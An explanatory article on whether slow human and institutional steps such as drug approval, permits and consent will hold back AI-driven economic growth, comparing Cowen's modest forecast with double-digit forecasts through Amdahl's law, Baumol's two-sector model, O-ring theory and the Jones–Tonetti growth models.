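# Human procedural bottlenecks and the speed of AI-driven economic growth

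## What is the dispute about human bottlenecks and AI-driven growth?

Economists and AI researchers disagree about how much artificial intelligence (AI) will speed up economic growth. Some expect growth to stay within a few percentage points of its long-run pace because production depends on slow human and institutional steps, such as drug trials, permits, professional approvals and decisions that require trust. Others expect AI to take over these steps, bypass them or prompt their reform, and forecast growth of 10 percent a year or more. A human procedural bottleneck is a step that requires a person or institution to act, consent or wait, and that limits the speed of a process whose other steps have sped up.

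Suppose, for example, that AI lets researchers find promising drug candidates ten times as fast. Each candidate must still go through trials in patients and a review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator. If trial sites and reviewers can handle only about as many candidates as before, the number of approved drugs barely rises and the extra candidates wait in a queue. The result depends on capacity, meaning how many cases a step can handle in a year. If trials and review took a long time but could handle any number of candidates at once, approvals would also rise tenfold, but some years later.

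Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, used this case in his February 2025 blog post *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*. He argues more generally that the more productive AI becomes, the more the human steps around it matter. Most products need several inputs, and when one becomes plentiful, the others limit output. In remarks to *The Economist*, excerpted in his blog post *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off*, he listed energy, shortages of data, human stupidity and sluggish institutions as possible limits besides regulation.

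Cowen emphasises the size of the sectors that change slowly. In a 2024 conference interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he put government consumption at about 18 percent of the US economy, healthcare at almost 20 percent and education at 6 or 7 percent, and said that adding nonprofits brought the total to half. He called these numbers guesses. The true share is probably somewhat lower because the categories overlap (public schools belong to both government and education, and many hospitals are nonprofits). He thinks it might take 30 years for other organisations to replace those that fail to use AI well. Slow sectors also tend to take up a rising share of spending, which economists call the Baumol effect or cost disease.

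Cowen estimates that AI will add about half a percentage point a year to growth. He calls this "very much a guess" and does not derive it from a model, since he doubts that the standard growth models can give reliable answers here. His evidence is mostly historical. Electricity arguably took up to forty years to spread through the economy, and growth in North America has stayed close to 2 percent a year through enormous technological change, for reasons he admits he cannot explain. That record is a good reason to be wary of forecasts far from 2 percent, but it is much weaker evidence that AI will add half a point rather than, say, two points.

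Cowen holds this view even though he is optimistic about AI's abilities. He writes that his optimism matches a weighted average of what he hears, often from people who work on the technology. He told Patel that he would not be shocked if a model regularly beat human experts on economics questions within three years. He trusts AI researchers on what AI will be able to do, and scholars who study how technologies spread on how long people will take to use it. A jump in drug approvals or national output would therefore be evidence against his view, but a more capable model would not.

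### The forecasts of double-digit growth

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects a far larger effect. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he wrote that sustained growth of 10 to 20 percent a year "may be possible". In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas cite a narrower range of 10 to 15 percent, which Amodei gave in *The New York Times* in February 2026.

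Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further. His *From AGI to Superintelligence* (2024) says economic growth could reach "30%/year and beyond", and quite possibly several doublings a year. He expects AI to automate AI research first. The much stronger systems that result would then take over research in other fields, solve robotics and run factories. Today, a company that keeps adding machines runs short of workers to operate them, so each new machine adds less output than the last. Robots that can do all the work would remove that limit and allow factories to build more factories.

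Aschenbrenner and Amodei both concede part of Cowen's point. Aschenbrenner allows that regulation may keep doctors and lawyers human and that society may resist the rapid spread of robot factories, both of which would hold down the growth statistics. But he expects an industrial explosion wherever people remove such barriers, and he suggests that competition might force them to do so in military production, for example. In Patel's interview *We are near the end of the exponential* (2026), Amodei said he worried that AI would discover drugs faster than the approval process could handle them and that "the pipeline will get jammed up", which is close to Cowen's own example. But he also thinks that AI will spread much faster than any earlier technology, and he wants regulators to reform drug approval.

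In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed that economists study the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task and how soon. Cowen quoted the passage in *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) and replied that he saw human imperfections, institutions and laws as tighter constraints than Amodei did. Both expect something other than intelligence to limit growth, but they disagree about how much of the economy those limits affect and how long they will last.

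The AI companies are not all on one side either. In *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact*, an interview with Cowen, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicted growth of 3 to 5 percent, partly because the physical world resists digital change. Moll and Imas believe that an explosion in AI capabilities has already begun, but they think 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years.

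Patel pointed out to Cowen that China's economy grew by about 10 percent a year for decades after Deng Xiaoping's reforms. Cowen answered that China had started from an income of around $200 a head. A poor country can grow by adopting machines and methods that richer countries have already developed, but the richest countries cannot grow this way. China's record shows that a large society can reorganise itself fast enough to sustain 10 percent growth, but it is weak evidence on whether an economy at the technological frontier could do the same.

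### GDP growth, explosive growth and takeoff

Growth here means the yearly percentage rise in real gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of the goods and services an economy produces, adjusted for inflation. The usual benchmark for the richest countries is 2 percent a year per person. Tom Davidson notes in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), a study for the funder Open Philanthropy, that growth per person in these countries has held steady for 150 years. Extrapolating from past growth in total world output gives about 3 percent a year.

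Explosive growth means growth roughly ten times as fast as the recent norm. Davidson sets the threshold at 30 percent a year for world output. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), also require the year's output to exceed 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year. This excludes growth that is only recovery. If a disaster cut world output from 100 to 70 and output rose to 95 the next year, it would have grown by 36 percent but would still be below its earlier peak. Amodei's 10 to 20 percent falls short by either definition, although it would be five to ten times the norm for rich countries. Aschenbrenner's 30 percent is at the threshold.

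Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Researchers can time it by AI's capabilities or by economic output, and the two measures may give different results. Davidson has used the time between AI that can do 20 percent of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, which is a measure of capability. A 2023 discussion on the blog Astral Codex Ten gives his estimate as about three years. Aschenbrenner expects the step from fully automated AI researchers to vastly superhuman systems to take about a year, or at most a few. He adds that people may still be getting haircuts as usual while this happens, because he is describing one small part of the economy. A fast takeoff in capabilities could therefore begin with little change in GDP.

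### What growth rates mean over fifteen years

People are bad at judging growth rates by feel because growth compounds. Moll and Imas suggest first deciding how much richer a country could plausibly be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate that implies. An economy that grows at a yearly rate *g* multiplies its output by (1 + *g*)^15 over 15 years. Doubling in that time takes growth of 4.7 percent a year, and a tenfold rise takes 16.6 percent.

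| Growth per year | Where the rate comes from | Output after 15 years | Output after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Long-run norm in rich countries | 1.35 times today's | 1.8 times |
| 2.5% | The norm plus Cowen's half point | 1.45 times | 2.1 times |
| 4.7% | Within the baseline of Moll and Imas | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | Low end of Amodei's range | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | Upper part of Amodei's range | 10 times | 100 times |
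| 30% | Aschenbrenner's figure | 51 times | 2,600 times |

These figures assume that the new growth rate starts at once, which is unlikely. If growth stayed at 2 percent for the first five years, a doubling by year 15 would require growth of 6.1 percent a year for the remaining ten years, and a tenfold rise would require almost 25 percent. Slow early adoption therefore makes the high forecasts for a fixed date much harder to meet.

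Half a point of extra annual growth would also raise measured output only modestly, which doesn't fit some of Cowen's language. He told Patel that it would "transform the entire world" over 30 to 40 years. After 40 years, an economy that grows at 2.5 percent a year is only about 22 percent larger than if it had grown at 2 percent. Daily life might change by more than that, since GDP captures new products imperfectly.

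### Four kinds of slow step

Whether slow steps can hold growth down for long depends on what makes them slow. Amodei lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, missing data, intrinsic complexity, constraints from humans, and physical laws. For procedures, it is more useful to sort slow steps by who or what could shorten the wait, which gives four kinds.

Some research is slow because biological processes take time. Cells need time to grow, animal experiments can take months, and studies of long-term effects in people can take decades. Greater intelligence does not shorten these waits, so AI can help only by making them unnecessary or reducing their number. Amodei suggests, for instance, that new methods might let biologists learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals. These methods must first be invented and shown to be reliable, so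 their benefits will come late, and some limits will remain.

Other delays come from rules. A clinical trial takes time for biological reasons, but it also involves paperwork and regulatory requirements that, in Amodei's opinion, add needless delay. AI can draft an application in minutes, but it can't change a date set by law. A legislature or agency can shorten such a wait without any scientific advance, so forecasting how long it will last means predicting what governments will do.

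A third cause of delay is that some decisions depend on a few particular people. Amodei told Patel that when a large company wants to adopt Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, its lawyers, security staff and compliance staff must approve it. Executives must also be convinced that it is worth perhaps $50 million, then explain the plan to the managers below them. Individual developers and start-ups adopt the same product many months earlier. AI can reduce the workload of these decision-makers by preparing their decisions, or by making the routine ones if the company allows it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects start-ups to make adoption easier for slow established firms, and adds that start-ups may displace those firms if this fails.

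Finally, some steps need consent or trust that people may withhold. Parents may prefer a human nanny however good the robot is, and a university's faculty senate may vote against using AI in teaching. Faster analysis doesn't help in these cases, because the people deciding don't lack time or information. AI can shorten the step only if it persuades them, if a good record wins them over, or if others can go ahead without their agreement. Progress in AI could even increase opposition. Cowen told Patel he expects much more of it once AI starts to change what the world looks like, including from people who see the benefits but raised their children for a different kind of life.

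One procedure can involve all four. A drug trial has to wait for the disease to run its course, meet the regulator's requirements, find doctors and reviewers who have time, and recruit willing patients. If the government abolished the regulator's requirements, the other three would remain.

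## How can a few slow tasks hold back a whole economy?

Suppose a company needs twelve months to bring out a new product. Design, testing and paperwork take nine of those months, and waiting for approvals takes the other three. If AI makes the nine months of work a hundred times faster, the work takes about three days and the whole project takes about 3.1 months, which is almost four times as fast as before. The company can't do better than four times, however good the AI becomes, because the three months of waiting would remain even if the work took no time.

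### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. If a fraction *p* of a process becomes *m* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole process becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*m*) times faster. As *m* grows without limit, this speedup approaches 1/(1 − *p*). *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era* (Hill and Marty, 2017) gives the example of a program that spends 75 percent of its time in one function. Even if that function became infinitely fast, the program would run at most four times faster. The company has the same limit because its work takes nine months out of twelve.

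Gene Amdahl, then an engineer at IBM, argued against computers that relied on many processors working side by side (Amdahl, 1967). He observed that about 40 percent of the instructions in a typical computing job were "housekeeping", such as moving data around, which the machine had to do in sequence. He thought engineers might halve that share in a specialised system but were unlikely to cut it to a third. Housekeeping alone would then limit the gain from extra processors to a factor of five to seven. He concluded that effort spent on the parallel part was wasted unless the sequential part improved at nearly the same rate.

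The law assumes that the process keeps the same steps. Amdahl pointed out that engineers had repeatedly overcome obstacles, although it was always hard to foresee how they would overcome the next one. The incentive to shorten a slow step also grows as the other steps speed up. Before AI, halving the company's approval time would have cut the project from 12 months to 10.5. With AI, the same reform cuts it from 3.1 months to 1.6, so the company finishes almost twice as fast.

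Amdahl's law also concerns the time one job takes. A company whose staff finish their work in three days could start many more products and have them all wait for approval at the same time. Extending the analysis from one process to a whole economy requires knowing where workers go when their old work disappears and how buyers respond when some things become cheap and others don't.

### Baumol's two sectors

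In *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967), the economist William Baumol divided the economy into a sector where output per hour grows steadily and one where it stays constant. He traced the difference to the role of labour. Someone who buys an air conditioner doesn't care how many hours of work went into it, so manufacturers can keep reducing them. But in teaching or live music, the labour is more or less the product. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of musicians' time, and critics and audiences wouldn't welcome an attempt to reduce it.

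Wages in the two sectors rise together in the long run, because otherwise workers would leave the one that paid less. Suppose that wages and productivity in the fast sector both rise by 2 percent a year. The cost of each air conditioner stays the same. The orchestra must also pay its musicians 2 percent more each year, but they produce no more concerts than before, so the cost of each concert rises by 2 percent a year. The Baumol effect results from these rising costs.

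What happens next depends on the buyers. Some slow activities shrink as they become more expensive, and Baumol mentions grand houses and hand-worked furniture. But if people insist on having the output of both sectors in fixed proportions, more and more workers must move to the slow sector, and growth in total output falls towards zero. With a constant workforce, Baumol's formula for the growth rate is

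*r* / (1 + *K*e^(*rt*))

where *r* is productivity growth in the fast sector, *t* is the number of years and *K* is the number of workers in the slow sector for each one in the fast sector at the start. If the sectors start out equal in size (*K* = 1) and *r* is 2 percent, total output grows by 1 percent a year at first, 0.54 percent after 50 years and 0.24 percent after 100 years. By then 88 percent of workers are in the slow sector.

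Faster progress only makes the slowdown come sooner. If productivity in the fast sector grew 30 percent a year, total output would grow 15 percent a year at first, but only 1.4 percent a year after ten years. In both examples, total output can never more than double, because moving every worker into the slow sector would only double that sector's output, and the fast sector's output has to stay in proportion to it.

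The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* describes an economy that produces think-pieces and buildings. AI that makes writing a hundred times faster may only double the size of this economy, because think-pieces are a poor substitute for buildings. Under Baumol's assumptions, the economy grows by a factor of 1.98 if half the workers start in each sector.

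The same essay cites evidence that actual economies behave somewhat like this. Food and televisions have become cheap relative to healthcare and education, which now take a larger share of income. Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson found that uneven innovation across sectors had slowed productivity growth in the United States. But fixed proportions are an extreme assumption, as Baumol recognized. He noted that broadcasting had created close substitutes for live performance, with very large gains in productivity. People can now listen to almost unlimited music for very little money, although a live concert still requires musicians to perform.

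### The O-ring model

Baumol's argument is about quantities, and the economist Michael Kremer made a related one about quality. His paper *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) models products that require many tasks, where a mistake in any one of them can ruin the result. The name comes from the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after rubber seals called O-rings became brittle in the cold. The quality of the shuttle's other parts could not make up for the failed seals.

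In the simplest version of O-ring theory, the expected value of a product is proportional to the chances that each task goes right, multiplied together. If ten tasks each have a 90 percent chance of success, the product has a 35 percent chance of coming out right. If AI then performs nine of them perfectly, the chance rises to 90 percent and stays there until someone improves the tenth. Hiring more people of the same skill doesn't help, because the encyclopedia entry *O-Ring Theory* explains that several low-skill workers cannot replace one high-skill worker in this model.

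The tenth task also becomes more valuable as the other nine improve. Perfecting it adds about 4 percentage points to the chance of success when the others are still unreliable, and 10 points once they are perfect. How carefully someone reviews the work at the end of an automated process may therefore matter more than before.

Faults can also spread between companies, because companies buy parts and services from each other. In *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, an earlier paper by the growth economist Charles Jones, this spread helps produce 50-fold income differences between countries. The result is theoretical, but it suggests that a few weak links could hold back whole economies.

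### Output when some tasks become free

Growth economists now mostly use a more general formula, in which a single number determines how well tasks can replace one another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, combine the outputs Yᵢ of many tasks into total output Y:

Y = (Σ αᵢ · Yᵢ^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weights αᵢ let some tasks matter more than others. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is 0, the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions, as in Baumol's slowdown. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, so a limited amount of any one task keeps total output finite even if the amounts of all the others are infinite. Jones and Tonetti call such tasks weak links. When σ is 1 or above, making a single task infinitely productive is enough to make total output infinite.

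The formula gives a simple answer to the question of how much an economy gains if some of its tasks become infinitely productive. Put those tasks into one group with output F and the remaining tasks into another with output R, so that

Y^ρ = a · F^ρ + b · R^ρ

where a and b are the weights of the two groups. Dividing both sides by Y^ρ turns the terms on the right into two shares that add up to 1. In a competitive market they are also the two groups' shares of total spending. Call the first group's share *s*. The remaining tasks then have the share 1 − *s*, which equals b · (R/Y)^ρ.

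Now let F become infinite. With σ below 1, ρ is negative, so F^ρ falls to zero and the first group drops out of the sum. If nothing else changes, the new output Y′ satisfies Y′^ρ = b · R^ρ. Dividing by the old Y^ρ gives (Y′/Y)^ρ = 1 − *s*, and therefore

Y′/Y = (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1 and the gain is 1/(1 − *s*). This is the same formula as Amdahl's limit, except that *s* is a share of spending rather than time.

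Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to software, which accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP. If AI made every task that software now performs infinitely productive, output would rise by about 2 percent at σ = 0.5 and by 0.9 percent at σ = 0.3, the value they prefer. They then suppose that AI does, with infinite productivity, the work that earns half of all labour income, roughly the cognitive half. Labour receives about two thirds of GDP, so *s* is one third. Output rises by 50 percent at σ = 0.5 and by 19 percent at σ = 0.3 (they round this down to 18).

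| Share of spending on the tasks that become infinitely productive | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.005 times | 1.009 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One third (half of all labour) | 1.11 times | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| One half | 1.19 times | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 95% | 2.1 times | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

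The economics blog Conversable Economist (2026) reports a similar calculation from an article by Jones, in which GDP rises by 19 percent when AI replaces half of all inputs. The table gives that result at σ = 0.2.

These numbers are small for infinite productivity, and they come from a calculation that deliberately leaves out new inventions and investment in additional machines. It also assumes that the people who used to do the automated work stay idle, which greatly affects the result.

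### Evidence on the elasticity of substitution

Economists have few direct measurements of σ between tasks, but many estimates of how easily companies replace workers with capital (machines, buildings and equipment). According to Jones and Tonetti, these estimates are "almost invariably" below 1. Among the studies they cite, a meta-analysis by Gechert and colleagues argues for an average of 0.3, Oberfield and Raval estimate 0.5 to 0.7, and Young estimates 0.4 to 0.5.

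They treat these numbers as upper limits for σ. When wages rise, a company can rely more on the tasks its machines already do, and it can also hand new tasks over to machines. The estimates include both responses, but σ describes only the first.

Computers provide a different kind of evidence. A chip today holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, companies would have shifted their spending towards it as it became cheaper. The share of US business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, but has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Computers took over more tasks during those years, which on its own would have raised their share, so the fall is fairly strong evidence that σ is below 1. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that people still have to decide which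 matrix to invert, even though computers do the inversion very quickly.

"Almost invariably" leaves room for a few studies that find values above 1, but those values are hard to reconcile with past growth. Aghion, Jones and Jones show in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that if σ were above 1 in research, ordinary investment in capital would be enough to produce explosive growth, even without any new automation. Rich countries have invested heavily for 150 years without explosive growth. In some economic models of AI, machines replace people perfectly, which is the opposite extreme from fixed proportions. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) puts the elasticity this requires far above existing estimates.

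So σ is probably below 1, but how far below makes a big difference. At σ = 0.7, the top of the range that Jones and Tonetti cite, automating half of all labour would raise output by 158 percent rather than 19 percent. All the estimates are also based on machines that could do only certain things, and AI that can learn new jobs may be easier to substitute for workers.

An average elasticity for the whole economy is a poor guide to any particular procedure. A builder can't make up for a missing permit with better drawings, so for that building the elasticity is zero. Given time, though, the builder's customers might rent an existing office or move to a city with easier rules. Many procedures probably have almost no substitutes at first and more as people reorganise around them.

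### If some tasks always need people

The gains in the table are one-off increases. Whether growth then continues depends on what happens to the tasks that remain.

Jones and Tonetti first suppose that 5 percent of tasks always need people. Work they think could stay human for at least several decades includes caring for a confused patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building and negotiating a delicate business deal. As machines become infinitely good at the other 95 percent, output rises 3.6-fold at σ = 0.3. After that, the economy grows only as fast as people get better at the remaining 5 percent.

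This ceiling exists only because σ is below 1. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) studies an economy in which some physical tasks always need people, but sets σ at 1. In its example, cognitive and physical work have equal weight, and computing power grows by 22 percent a year. Once AI does all the cognitive work, output grows by about 10 percent a year, although physical work stays constant. In this case, permanent human tasks halve the effect of growing computing power but do not stop output from growing.

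If machines can eventually do every task, including the last 5 percent, the ceiling disappears. Output then depends only on how many machines there are and how productive they are, and machines can build more machines. Suppose the economy invests 20 percent of its output, each dollar of machinery produces 40 cents of output a year, and 5 percent of machines wear out each year. The stock of machines grows by 3 percent a year. If technical progress doubles the productivity of machines to 80 cents, the stock grows by 11 percent. Better technology now raises the growth rate, so growth keeps accelerating as technology improves. If machines also do all the research, Aghion and colleagues show that output can become infinite in a finite time. No real economy could do that, but the result shows how strong the feedback in their equations is.

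In a case between these two, people's share of tasks could shrink towards zero but never reach it. Aghion and colleagues simulate an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year and there is no other technical progress. Growth settles at 2 percent a year. Workers do a vanishing share of the tasks but still receive about two thirds of all income, because their tasks are the scarce ones. The simulation resembles the record of rich countries, so 150 years of steady growth are compatible with the automation of almost all tasks.

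Theory alone doesn't settle what happens in this middle case. Jones and Tonetti constructed versions with and without explosive growth. Automation shifts income towards the owners of machines, while the falling price of what machines make shifts it back towards workers. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models automation that spreads as companies accumulate data, and there the shift towards owners is stronger even when σ is below 1. Aghion and colleagues write that economists don't yet know enough about how automation happens to say which effect will be stronger.

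The tasks that hold an economy back needn't be done by people. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, but power plants have improved only modestly, and the laws of thermodynamics limit further gains. Aghion and colleagues conclude that even an economy run entirely by superintelligent machines might grow slowly if it depended on something the machines could not improve.

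*Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), from the investing blog Bayesian Investor, turns this point against Jones. It argues that σ no longer matters once the weak links aren't human labour. The blogger expects robots to do general physical work about as well as people by around 2030, and growth to depend mainly on things like energy after that. People may still care for dementia patients, but factories can expand without that care.

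σ would no longer tie growth to human labour, but it would still determine how much an energy shortage limits output. The point about dementia care holds better for factory output than for GDP, because if people spend a growing share of their income on care by other people, measured growth could stay low while industrial production grew rapidly.

### Where the freed workers go

The 3.6-fold gain depends on nobody changing jobs. Suppose an economy uses only labour, with the same number of workers on every task, and σ is 0.3. Machines then become infinitely productive at 95 percent of the tasks. If the workers who lose their jobs stay idle, the remaining 5 percent of tasks have the same workforce as before, and output rises 3.6-fold. If they can all move to the remaining tasks, each of these has twenty times as many workers, and output rises about 72-fold (20 × 3.6).

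The extra factor of 20 doesn't depend on σ. Automating a fraction β of the tasks in this economy multiplies output by (1/(1 − β))^(σ/(1 − σ)) if workers can't move and by (1/(1 − β))^(1/(1 − σ)) if they can.

The same correction applies when AI takes over half of all labour. If the displaced workers all join the other half and do that work equally well, while the amount of capital stays fixed, output at σ = 0.3 rises by 48 percent rather than 19. The dynamic models of Aghion and colleagues and of Jones and Tonetti do let labour move, so the small numbers in the table are not their forecasts.

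It matters a great deal whether adding people would speed up a slow procedure. An agency with a backlog of applications can hire reviewers, and an economy in which AI does most other work would have plenty of candidates. Training them takes time, and the agency needs the money and political support to hire them, but twenty times as many competent reviewers could handle roughly twenty times as many cases. However, if the rules require a year of follow-up for each patient in a trial, extra doctors can follow more patients but can't shorten the year.

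Research and tools can also shift towards the slow tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas come from a single pool and improve all tasks at once. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that companies would have strong incentives to direct innovation at the bottlenecks. He adds that in the model, either people or machines do each task, whereas in practice people often use AI to do their own jobs better. A reviewer who uses AI to check the tables in an application might get through several times as many cases, even if the law still requires a human decision on each one.

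### Delay, cap and cycle

As with drug approvals, a fixed wait only delays a gain, while limited capacity caps it. Suppose AI helps developers send a planning office 1,000 applications a year instead of 100. If each application must stay open for objections for two years, but the office can keep any number open at once, the number of permits also rises tenfold after a two-year delay.

Now suppose there is no waiting period, but the office can decide only 120 cases a year. The number of permits rises by 20 percent and stays there. The queue grows by 880 applications a year, so after five years 4,400 are waiting and a new applicant faces a wait of almost 37 years. This is a cap, which differs from a delay in that the wait gets longer when more applications arrive. If the office can expand its staff by only 3 percent a year and they work no faster, permits will also grow by 3 percent a year,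 however many applications AI produces.

A single delay lowers the level of an economy's output but doesn't change its later growth rate. Suppose AI could raise growth from 2 to 10 percent a year, but slow procedures delay this by five years. At any later date, the economy is 31 percent smaller than it would have been without the delay. A delay of the same length also reduces output more when growth is faster. Being two years behind means 4 percent less output in an economy that grows by 2 percent a year, and 41 percent less in one that grows by 30 percent.

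A fixed wait limits the growth rate if it recurs in every cycle of a process. Suppose engineers improve a machine in two-year cycles, with one year of design and one year of required field testing, and each cycle doubles the machine's performance. Performance then grows by 41 percent a year. If AI reduces the design time to almost nothing, a cycle takes about one year and growth rises to about 100 percent a year. Growth can't exceed 100 percent as long as each cycle only doubles performance and has to wait for the previous test to finish.

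The engineers could still try to make larger gains in each cycle. If AI found designs that quadrupled performance each time, growth would be 300 percent a year even though testing still took a year. They could also test ten designs at once and build the next version on the best one, provided the test sites have room for all ten.

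## How strong is the brake in growth models fitted to data?

Early estimates of AI's effect on growth were small. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu suggested that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to the growth of total factor productivity (TFP) over the next decade. TFP growth is the growth in output that extra labour and capital don't explain. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and put the figure at 0.7 points. Over ten years, AI would make the economy at most 1 percent larger on Acemoglu's estimate and about 7 percent larger on theirs.

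Two models from 2026 allow for much larger effects. Jones and Tonetti fit theirs to US data since 1950 and simulate growth far into the next century. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) covers only the years to 2030 and compares three scenarios for how fast AI improves and spreads. Both models treat tasks as weak links, with an elasticity of substitution σ below 1.

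Jones is an author of both, so their agreement isn't independent evidence. He has been on leave from Stanford since 30 June 2026 to work for Anthropic, according to the author's note in *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation of his article *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. The March 2026 version of the Jones and Tonetti paper predates that job.

### US growth since 1950

In Jones and Tonetti's model, companies hand a task to machines once machines can do it more cheaply than people. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, because the machines keep improving while people improve slowly. TFP growth then has two parts:

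TFP growth = *b* + *s* × *m*

Here *b* is the growth from people getting better at their tasks and from all other sources, *m* is how much faster machines improve than people, in percentage points a year, and *s* is capital's share of income. In US private business from 1950 to 2023, TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year and *s* averaged 0.35. Jones and Tonetti find that *b* was at most −0.1 and *m* at least 3.6. Nearly all TFP growth therefore came from machines improving at tasks they had taken over.

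Jones and Tonetti calculate *b* from labour productivity, which grew by 2.3 percent a year after an adjustment for labour's share of income. Part of that growth arises because automation leaves people with fewer tasks, so each remaining task gets more workers. If machines take over 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, this adds 1.7/(1 − σ) percentage points to annual growth, or 2.4 points at σ = 0.3. That is slightly more than the full 2.3 percent, so none of the growth is left to attribute to people getting better at their work. TFP already excludes gains from education, which makes this result less surprising. They doubt that a graduate today inverts matrices without a computer much better than one did in 1950.

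They then calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving but taken over no new tasks after 1950. Because σ is below 1, companies would have spent a shrinking share of their money on tasks machines already did. Capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero instead of reaching 42 percent, and better machines would have added very little to output. Private business would have lost at least 87 percent of its TFP growth.

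The losses are smaller for single industries, partly because most of those calculations hold automation fixed only from 1987 on. They are 57 percent in motor vehicles, 50 percent in retail and in software, and 20 percent in computers. All these figures assume that machines would have improved just as fast without new tasks to take over, although the authors presume that research effort would have shifted.

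If the same pattern holds for AI, getting better at the work it already does will add less and less to growth. AI will have to keep moving into new tasks, so barriers to its use matter even if its abilities improve quickly.

### The share of tasks that machines do

The automation rate of 1.7 percent is the least certain number in this calculation. Official statistics don't record which tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. For each industry, it listed 100 or more essential tasks that people could do in principle and that existed in both 1950 and today. It then estimated the share of each task that machines did in each decade. The average share for private business rises from 33 percent in 1950 to 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023.

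These estimates have no margins of error yet, though the authors plan to repeat the queries many times to produce them. In their January 2026 version, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. They have tested how much the findings for private business depend on it and on σ:

| Assumption | Growth from people and other sources (*b*), at most | Machines' lead over people (*m*), at least | TFP growth lost if automation had stopped in 1950, at least |
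|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 0.4% a year | 2.2 points | 57% |
| σ = 0.3 | −0.1% | 3.6 points | 87% |
| σ = 0.5 | −0.9% | 6.2 points | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, half the automation rate | 1.1% | 0.1 points | No figure |

A loss above 100 percent means that TFP would have fallen. The row for σ = 0.5 is also hard to believe because it implies that people became worse at their work year after year, or that the economy used its resources less and less efficiently. If the ChatGPT estimates are about right, a lower σ fits the data better.

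If the true automation rate is half of ChatGPT's estimate, the evidence no longer supports the main finding. Machines might then have improved barely faster than people, and almost all TFP growth could have come from better workers and other sources. An error of that size seems possible when a language model estimates what share of a factory's tasks machines did in 1957.

### Two simulations of future growth

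To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Part of each year's output pays for research, which produces ideas that make machines much better and people slightly better. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and funds more research. People improve by 0.5 percent a year, and σ is 0.3.

In the first simulation, AI continues past patterns, and machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than under constant growth. Jones and Tonetti run this simulation with three endings: machines eventually do every task, 3 percent of tasks always need people, or the share that needs people shrinks towards zero without reaching it. The three paths look the same for the first 75 years, so whether a few tasks always need people hardly affects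 growth this century.

In the second simulation, the whole economy behaves like the computer sector, where machines improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

The calendar dates in the second simulation deserve little weight because it starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2 percent, a jump the real economy hasn't made. It makes more sense to place the explosion about 40 years after the whole economy starts to improve like computers. Jones and Tonetti regard the two simulations as extremes and expect a mix of both.

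The numbers are still changing. In slides from May 2026, Jones shows growth of 7.3 percent in 2030 and 13 percent in 2040 for the second simulation, while the results of the first are almost unchanged.

Growth in the very long run depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ, which is roughly

Φ ≈ (*p* + *x*/(1 − σ)) / *g*

where *p* is how fast people improve (0.5 percent a year), *x* is the automation rate and *g* is the initial growth of total output (3 percent a year, including population growth). If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. It is 0.95 in the first simulation and about 2 in the second, which has an automation rate of 4 percent.

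If Φ is below 1, growth eventually settles at Φ*n*/(1 − Φ), where *n* is population growth. With population growth of 1 percent and a Φ of 0.95, the rate is 19 percent a year. So even the slow simulation ends with growth near the top of Amodei's range, but it takes far longer than a century to reach it.

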